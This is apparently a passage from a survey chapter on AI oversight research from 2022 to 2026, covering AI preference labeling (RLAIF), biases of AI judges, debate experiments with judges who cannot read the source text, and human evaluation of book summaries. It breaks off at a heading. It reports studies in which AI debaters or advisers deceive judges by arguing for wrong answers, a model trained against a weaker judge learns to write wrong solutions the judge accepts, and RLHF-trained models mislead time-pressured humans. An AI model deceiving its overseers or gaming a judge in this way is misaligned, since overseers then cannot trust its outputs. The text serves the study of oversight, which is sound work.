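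InstructGPT's other results suggest that it had mainly become better at following instructions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause real-world harm.

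## 2022–2026: AI raters in place of human raters

People spent thousands of hours rating pairs of summaries for OpenAI's Reddit experiment. A capable language model can read the same pairs and pick the better summary in each, and researchers can train a reward model on these choices, called AI preference labels.

The approach comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. A model read a conversation and two possible replies, then chose between the replies using one of 16 written principles. Under one principle, it had to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team combined 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

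People judged the resulting assistant to be more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels, but this was not a fair test of the two kinds of label. The raters who supplied the human labels had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the people who compared the finished assistants had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection. A cleaner test needed human and AI labels for the same pairs of texts, and OpenAI's published comparisons of Reddit summaries could supply the human labels.

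### How a model labels a pair of summaries

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran that test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They used the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the labeler. Its prompt defined the four scales that OpenAI's raters had used (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), then gave a Reddit post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.

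The labeler first wrote a short explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=". They then read the probabilities the labeler gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. Suppose "1" gets 0.60 and "2" gets 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two so that they add to 1 gives 0.75 for summary 1 and 0.25 for summary 2.

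Language models often favor a summary because of its place in the prompt, so the researchers ran every pair twice, in both orders. Continuing the example:

| Order | Probability for the first summary | Probability for the second summary | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B, then A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

Either order alone would mislead, since one strongly favors A and the other slightly favors B. A model would produce these figures if it gave A a probability of 0.60 on its merits and added 0.15 to whichever summary came first. Averaging fully cancels this bonus if it is the same in both orders. If a model always chose the first summary, the average would be 0.50 for every pair, and the labels would contain no information. Position bias therefore weakens the averaged labels instead of making them wrong, but averaging doubles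 the computation.

The reward model then trains on the averaged label. A human choice of A counts as a probability of 1, while this label counts as 0.60, so the loss is

loss = −0.60 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.40 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.60, which means that A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. Bai and colleagues had found that graded labels like this worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when their labeler wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually settled on one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They got better results by clamping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

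Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the AI labeling.

### Human and AI labels on the same posts

The AI labeler agreed with the human raters on 78.0% of pairs. Lee and colleagues consider this good, because people in OpenAI's data agreed with each other an estimated 73–77% of the time. But they measured the labeler's agreement only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. Those pairs are probably easier than average, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

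The prompt's wording made a small difference. Without the definitions and the written explanation, agreement was 76.1%. Worked examples did not help, and adding eight of them to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

The researchers next trained one reward model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, and used each to train a policy. Both policies started from the same small version of PaLM 2, which had been trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' summaries. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named in each row, with and without a statistical correction for length. It also includes two variants in which a small version of PaLM 2 was the labeler.

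| Comparison | Preferred | Preferred, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels vs. cloned model | 71% | 59% |
| Trained on human labels vs. cloned model | 73% | 61% |
| Trained on AI labels vs. trained on human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Trained on a small labeler's labels vs. cloned model | 68% | 59% |
| Trained on a small labeler's direct scores vs. cloned model | 74% | 65% |
| Small labeler's direct scores vs. small labeler's labels | 60% | 56% |

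The policies trained on human labels and on the large labeler's labels were about equally good. More than half of their apparent advantage over the cloned model came from length, since their summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters and the cloned model's averaged 132. Training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone. The researchers relied partly on a language model's judgments to choose the final version of each of the first two policies, including the one trained on human labels, which slightly blurs the contrast between them.

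The method also worked for dialogue. Evaluators rating helpfulness preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting point 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human labels. In a separate test, they judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

#### Faithfulness

Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The latter wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post asked no such question. OpenAI's reward models had similarly given higher scores to summaries that ended by asking for advice.

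To check these impressions, evaluators ranked the two policies' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote each summary. The differences were not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 could easily miss a moderate difference. One example in the paper contradicts the impression about accuracy. In the post, a teenager had bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr. The policy trained on human labels included both prices, while the one trained on AI labels wrote that the computer had cost 7,000 kr.

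#### Smaller labelers

Agreement with people fell from 78.0% for the largest version of PaLM 2 to 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. Position bias was part of the reason. For 18% of pairs, the largest version chose the same position even after the order was swapped, usually the first. The smallest did so for 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second.

Yet the smallest labeler, which was the same size as the policy, produced a policy that people preferred to the cloned model 68% of the time. The large labeler's 71% was not statistically significantly higher, and the gap disappeared after correcting for length. Averaging the two orders probably turned most of the position-driven choices into nearly neutral labels, and reward models can learn from somewhat noisy labels.

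Agreement with human labels is only a rough guide to how well training will turn out. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on labels from the simplest and the most detailed prompts, whose agreement with human labels differed by only two percentage points. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, even though its reward model predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% compared with 77.9%). Chance may explain part of this result, since there was only one policy of each kind.

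#### Skipping the reward model

A reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. In a variant called direct RLAIF, the labeler instead scores each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers weight each possible score by its probability. If the labeler gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is

6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1

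They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. With the small labeler, this worked better than training a reward model on its labels. But the labeler has to run throughout training, which takes a lot of compute if the labeler is large.

Direct scoring keeps the reward from going stale, but a policy can still learn to write whatever the labeler overrates. Overoptimization also happens with AI labels. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained on them for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In Lee and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels both often added stray periods and spaces to the ends of summaries, which the researchers removed before the evaluation.

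### What agreement with people can show

The Google researchers checked every stage of their experiment against human judgment. They compared the AI labels with human labels, tested the reward models on human choices, and asked people to rank the finished summaries. People could have done all the labeling themselves because the posts were short. The experiment therefore shows that AI can save effort on work people can judge, but not that AI labels are right on work people can't judge.

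*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one text with the probability that a model does. The result then depends on how closely the second matches the first. This is a sensible test when people's preferences are reliable. When they are not, it can favor the wrong labeler. Suppose that people pick the better of two summaries only 60% of the time because they have not read the book, and that an AI labeler is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on

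0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

or 58% of pairs. A labeler that copied every human mistake would agree on 100% of pairs and be right on only 60%.

AI raters that agree with people about equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on two sets of comparisons. The first used experts' preferences between chatbot answers as the standard, and the second used objectively correct answers in fields including mathematics and coding. The models agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their accuracy on the second set ranged from 65% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts 84% and 85% of the time, but scored 66% and 96% on the objective answers.

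The best of these models judge well on problems that many people could not check, which is encouraging for oversight. But the researchers could measure this only because they already had the correct answers. To check a summary of a new novel in the same way, someone would first have to read the book.

### Biases of AI raters

An AI labeler can also differ from human judgment in consistent ways, and a policy trained on its labels will learn to exploit these biases. Most studies of them test models that judge finished answers, but labeling for training is the same task, since the model reads two texts and picks one.

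#### Position

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare AI-written summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the models had to choose a winner, they picked the same position in both orders of the summaries for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt layout. In seven of eight set-ups, they favored the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the beginning of the prompt to the end could reverse the bias.

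On other material, the order of the answers affects newer models much less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), models compared answers to a wide range of user questions. For five models from 2026, swapping the answers changed 1 to 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Zarei and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and the summaries in their study were the same length and very similar in content, so the models had little besides order to base a choice on.

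Using cheaper models may bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return only a probability for each option, with no explanation. These cost a small fraction as much as the other 2026 models, but swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, on questions with known answers, verdicts that changed when the order was swapped were correct 47–51% of the time, about the same as chance, while verdicts that stayed the same were correct 60–69% of the time. This supports averaging the verdicts from both orders, which gives order-dependent pairs a nearly neutral label. Zarei and colleagues instead let the models declare a tie and had them analyze both summaries in writing first. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%, but the models then picked the same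 winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, so most pairs no longer yielded a clear preference.

#### Length

Swapping the order of the summaries does not correct a preference for length. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the writers were free to choose the length, though the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. As with the Reddit summaries, some of the original preference for longer summaries may have been justified.

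Other studies try to separate length from quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people rated two responses equally good but an AI judge preferred one, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, the measured preference for longer responses was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. Both studies suggest that AI judges favor length somewhat more than people do.

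But not all models share this preference. When Lukassen and colleagues had a model pad the better of two answers with redundant phrases, the five models from 2026 rated it less favorably, changing 10% to 19% of their verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of its five judges favored answers expanded without new facts, while Claude slightly disfavored them. Developers therefore have to measure each labeler's length bias rather than apply a standard correction.

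#### A model's own style

If a labeler favors its own way of writing, it may reward a policy for sounding like the labeler. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank each medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from other models. A model that writes strong answers then does not count as biased just for ranking them highly.

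Some apparent self-preference comes from a lack of ability. A model that cannot solve a problem may endorse its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong, and it might endorse another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using answers from other models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant bias.

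*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models wrongly favor their own incorrect answers mainly on problems they are bad at solving. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias. If a labeler and a policy are copies of the same model, the labels will tend to be least reliable on the policy's hardest tasks. For oversight, it matters little whether this happens because the labeler prefers its own output or because it can't recognize the errors.

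AI judges of summaries show a related bias in favor of AI writing in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 AI judgments between human-written and AI-written summaries. All but one of the models tested preferred the AI-written summary more when the two summaries shared less wording. Zarei and colleagues, who compared only AI-written summaries, found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had also written some of them.

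#### Tone

The largest bias Lukassen and colleagues found in the newest models concerned tone. Rewriting one of two correct answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29% to 38% of verdicts, mostly by making the better answer lose. The rewriting may also have made answers less clear, so some of these changes may have been reasonable.

### AI feedback in leading models

Developers of leading models now use AI feedback routinely. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists reinforcement learning from AI feedback alongside RLHF. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it had used a model with access to its written safety rules to score answers when training its o-series reasoning models. DeepSeek reported the same month that its V3 model supplied some of its own feedback by voting on answers to open-ended questions. Companies seldom publish what share of their feedback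 comes from AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment remains.

Debate and recursive reward modeling, both proposed in 2018 for scalable oversight, use AI to help a person judge, whereas AI preference labels replace the person's judgment. People still write the principles and can check a sample of the labels, but that check is limited by their own ability to judge.

According to Bai and colleagues, a supervisor can oversee powerful systems in this way only if its abilities keep pace with theirs and it stays aligned with people's goals. They also warn that automating more decisions could make those decisions harder to see. Lee and colleagues recommend that the judgments of trained human experts remain the standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

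## 2022–2026: Judges who may not read the text

To test whether a debate between two AI systems helps a judge, researchers need both a judge who can't check the answer herself and a separate way to know which side is right.

The withheld-source design meets both conditions easily. Researchers choose a short story and a question whose answer they already know. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose to reveal. Like the rater with a book summary, she depends on others' accounts of a text she has not read, but here the researchers can count how often she is right.

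The questions usually come from QuALITY, the dataset Bowman and colleagues used when they gave people five minutes with a story and a chatbot. Researchers keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

### Readers with a time limit

The first experiments let judges see the story only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers argued for correct and incorrect answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge picked their correct answer and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

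Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding quotations raised this slightly, to 73.3%, but adding arguments to the quotations did not raise it further (71.7%). Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after being misled.

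The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), mostly the same researchers added a counter-argument to each argument, selected 16 stronger judges and gave them five minutes. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off a group of people. The choices were delivering them unharmed to its masters, which was correct, or to bounty hunters. The argument for bounty hunters was that they want their captives unharmed, and it quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

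Judges who saw only the quotations and the story were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72–73% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The arguments still had no effect when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

In both experiments, a judge who distrusted the writers could search the story instead, and reading the arguments left her less time to do so. The results therefore show that spending a few minutes on the arguments was no more useful than spending them on the text. They are weaker evidence about whether arguments help a judge who cannot look at the text at all.

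### One round without the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story. Its 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Because the stories are science fiction, general knowledge is of little use. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

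With the question about the alien ship, a round would go like this:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and says how likely she thinks each one is.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, up to 250 of them for quotations, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are word for word. One debater quotes the remark about damaged passengers as a sign of bounty hunters. The other quotes the plan to question and examine them.
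3. The judge reads both statements and updates her probabilities. She may also comment or ask a question, such as where the story mentions bounty hunters.
4. She either ends the debate or asks for another round, in which the debaters take turns and can answer each other.

The judge's score is

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked to continue. Suppose that she is 70% sure. If her confidence is justified, stopping gives her an expected score of −0.88. If another round would make her 80% sure, her expected score would be −0.72, or −0.77 after the charge for continuing, so she should continue. A round that would only make her 72% sure is not worth the charge.

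Without the penalty, the debaters could eventually reveal the whole story. They could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in each round, and human debaters revealed only 3.5% over a complete debate.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a set-up Michael and colleagues call consultancy. The adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and had twice as many characters per turn as a debater. The researchers meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model argues well for both.

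### People and models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) repeated the design with stronger AI debaters and added AI judges. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
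| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The full-text figures for people are estimates. In the first study, the "no help" figure comes from the even probabilities that judges started with. In the second, the people without help answered a different set of questions.

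In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser, a dishonest adviser withheld the key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. An opposing debater has a strong incentive to reveal that evidence. But the difference in judge accuracy, 84% with debate and 74% with a single adviser, was only just statistically significant. The researchers also introduced the adviser sessions several months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants.

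Debate produced no gain with GPT-4, mainly because the model performed poorly in both roles. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when defending the wrong answer, and judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%).

The judges look better by accuracy than by score. They lost points for extra rounds and for confident mistakes. A judge who stopped immediately and answered 50–50 would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and below −1 in the other three conditions.

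Khan and colleagues got more out of their AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another copy of GPT-4 Turbo found most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument. A common way to express the benefit is the share of the gap between no help and full access that debate closes. For the AI judge, this is

(76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.63

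or a little over three-fifths.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. When training a model, a developer without an answer key can reward it only for convincing the judge. That reward would have favored true answers in these debates and better deception with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, not by training them to win.

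### What the quotations do

Khan and colleagues used a simple program to check quotations. It marked a quotation as verified only if its exact wording appeared in the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without such a check, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge without the story would have no way to find out.

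To see how much the check mattered, the researchers gave an AI judge arguments alone, quotations alone, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the side with the wrong answer could then explain away the evidence. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because they make debates easier for people to read.

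This result undercuts one common reason for withholding the text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY debates, states that the design makes the judge decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". But in Khan and colleagues' test, most of the useful information was in the quotations.

A verified quotation can still mislead. A program can confirm that the ship in the story says its masters want the passengers undamaged, but that does not show that the masters are bounty hunters. The other debater cannot quote the absence of bounty hunters, so the best reply is a passage that gives the masters' real purpose. The judge depends on that debater to find it.

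*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a comparison that helps separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of letting them answer each other. In one condition, the judge read the cases of two advisers who supported opposite answers but did not respond to each other.

| Questions | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
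|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, almost all of the gain came from hearing a second side. On the harder ones, the second side accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points and the exchange between debaters for the other 3.7. Much of debate's advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from showing the judge evidence for both answers, which a simpler method could also do.

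### When the judge is merely weaker

If debate helps because the judge lacks the text, it should help less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Three tasks withheld an article or explanation from the judge. Five withheld nothing and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the last used questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models were tested as judges. The table compares the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when answering alone, without the article.

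| Judge | Text withheld | Nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images. When there was an article, every judge, including the weakest, did best by reading it. Khan and colleagues had found similar results in earlier tests that withheld nothing from the judge. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and the judge, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten standard tests. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also did not benefit from GPT-4's debates.

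Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat a single adviser when nothing was withheld from the judge. They concede that this comparison favors debate, because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they also tested cases where the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. With a single adviser, the judge tended to agree whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge reject wrong answers much more often, but also accept right ones slightly less often. Rejecting wrong answers probably matters more for training, since a judge who approves a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

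The two kinds of task also produced different mistakes. Khan and colleagues examined debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, a mistake a better debater could have avoided. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates about logic puzzles and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11. The debater on the correct side had often pointed out the flaw in the other's reasoning, but the judge did not make use of it. Twelve transcripts is a small sample, and the judge was as capable as the debaters, but the transcripts show how debate can fail even when the judge already has the necessary information.

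### Later tests, mostly with nothing withheld

Researchers have since concentrated on tasks where the judge can see the whole problem, and their results are mixed, as they were in 2024. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the accuracy of AI judges. They were more accurate with debate, although speaking order affected their verdicts.

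Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

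In the pairings that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first objection. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They suggest that some of the gains in withheld-source experiments came from retrieving evidence, not from checking answers better.

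In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. The gain may overstate how much the debate helped, because participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answer would also have raised their accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

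All these studies used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

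The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because debate had not removed the judge's bias toward longer text.

Human judges can also be misled. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rhetorical tricks by either side shifted people's verdicts about detective stories they had not read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people working under a time limit accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had been trained on human feedback.

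### Missing text or missing ability

The accuracies of 84% and 88% in the QuALITY debates probably overstate how well judges would do when supervising AI that reasons better than people do. The QuALITY judges lacked only the text, so they could still understand a good quotation from it. A judge with a competence gap may be unable to use the evidence she has, like the AI judge that overlooked correct objections in the logic puzzles.

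Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges faced only a limited kind of expertise gap, and Khan and colleagues add that future models may be stronger in reasoning or other skills. Kenton and colleagues doubt that overseers will have anything as dependable as the quotation check. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but usually not that a step in a scientific argument is sound. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the core difficulty in designing such studies is simulating the gap between people and superhuman AI.

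Some results from 2026 were positive. Critics helped some judges with programming problems and puzzles where the judges could see all the information, and they improved training in mathematics. But these gains depended on which models were paired or on careful limits, and the best accuracy in mathematics rose by only about 2 points.

For long documents, the withheld-source design reproduces a real limit on the judge. Someone who has to approve a summary of a novel, or a report on thousands of pages of records, has limited access to the source, and quotations she can verify would help her. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list summaries of long documents among the tasks that most need methods like debate.

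Even so, judging the QuALITY debates is easier than judging a book summary. The stories are far shorter than a novel, and the judge chooses between two answers. A summary contains many claims, any of which could be false, and it may leave out something important that nobody has thought to ask about. Debaters can quote a passage that contradicts a claim, but they will struggle to quote a theme that develops over 30 chapters. Even with short stories, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong.

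## 2022–2026: Checking book summaries against people who read the book

Wu and colleagues had to cut books into pieces because GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test of how well models understand new novels, notes that Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 could process millions of tokens at once. The novels that researchers use for such tests average roughly 100,000 to 120,000 tokens, so a model can now read a whole novel and summarize it in a single step. People still read at the same speed. The raters of 2021 needed over 12 hours for a book, and anyone who wants to know whether a summary is accurate must still find someone who has read the book or trust a judge who hasn't.

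*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested models on summaries of 150 words or more. In 101 of them (62%), no person judged any summaries, and another 17 had people judge only short summaries. Of the remaining 44, only 12 reported how well their raters agreed.

### Paying people to read

For *SQuALITY* (2022), Wang, Pang and colleagues hired 18 freelancers and students to read 100 science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. Many of the stories also appear in QuALITY, the collection used in the debate experiments. Reading a story took 20 to 40 minutes, so the researchers used each reading for both writing and reviewing. Each story had four readers, who each wrote five summaries of it, one of the plot and four answering specific questions. Each reader then reviewed the other three's work, marking factual errors and ranking the summaries.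 This produced 2,000 summaries at about $6 each.

Some of the writers later rated summaries of 20 stories without knowing which ones a model had written. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human-written summaries an average of 91 and the best model's summaries 28. The ROUGE-1 scores, which are based on words shared with reference summaries, were 46.6 and 41.5. Another model, BART, had seen only the first 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of an average story. Its summaries received 18 points from the writers and a ROUGE-1 score of 40.2.

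Across all the summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.63 with the readers' ratings, because it scored human-written summaries above model-written ones. Among the models' summaries alone, the correlation was −0.07, so ROUGE-1 would not have helped a researcher choose between two models.

#### Can highlighted passages replace reading?

It would be cheaper to show a rater only the relevant passages. Krishna and colleagues tested this approach with clauses from human-written summaries of the same stories. They altered half of the clauses, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and asked people whether each clause was true to the story.

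Raters were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with relevant sentences highlighted, whether a program had picked the sentences or the researchers had picked them by hand. The program's highlights cut the time raters spent on each of the first five clauses of a summary from 116 seconds to 85. After that, the raters knew the story, and highlights saved them little time.

The researchers also questioned five raters who had used highlights to check summaries written by models. Three said the highlights would not have been enough without reading the whole text, and two said the highlights would sometimes have been enough for the stories. False statements caused the most trouble. No passage supports an invented event, so a careful rater has to search the entire text before rejecting it.

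The 93% is far higher than the 27% of planted flaws that unassisted raters found in OpenAI's critique study. The OpenAI raters had to find the flaws themselves, while Krishna and colleagues pointed raters to one clause at a time and used cruder errors. Checking clause by clause also made raters more consistent. When people gave a whole story summary a single score for faithfulness, the average standard deviation was 18.5 points out of 100. When they judged every clause and the researchers averaged the results, the standard deviation fell to 6.8.

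### What people can see without the book

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, studied what a person can judge from the summary alone and did not try to measure accuracy. GPT-4 summarized 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, in two ways. Four experienced proofreaders, given only the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote down what confused them. This took about half an hour per summary and cost $3,000 in total.

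The proofreaders marked 1,193 problems. When they checked one another's work, they agreed that 79.7% of the marked passages were confusing. GPT-4 did almost as well at the same task (78.2%), so the researchers used it to score more models. The resulting metric, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences in a summary that have no such problem.

In one summary, a man named Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia. A proofreader who had gathered that Cynthia was Proctor's mother asked how a mother and son could marry. She could tell something was wrong, but not which statement was false. Other errors don't make a summary harder to follow, so a reader can't notice them without knowing the book. When Anthropic's Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, it named the wrong woman as one character's mother. When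 it read the book in large pieces, it also left out the first generation's whole story.

### What readers caught

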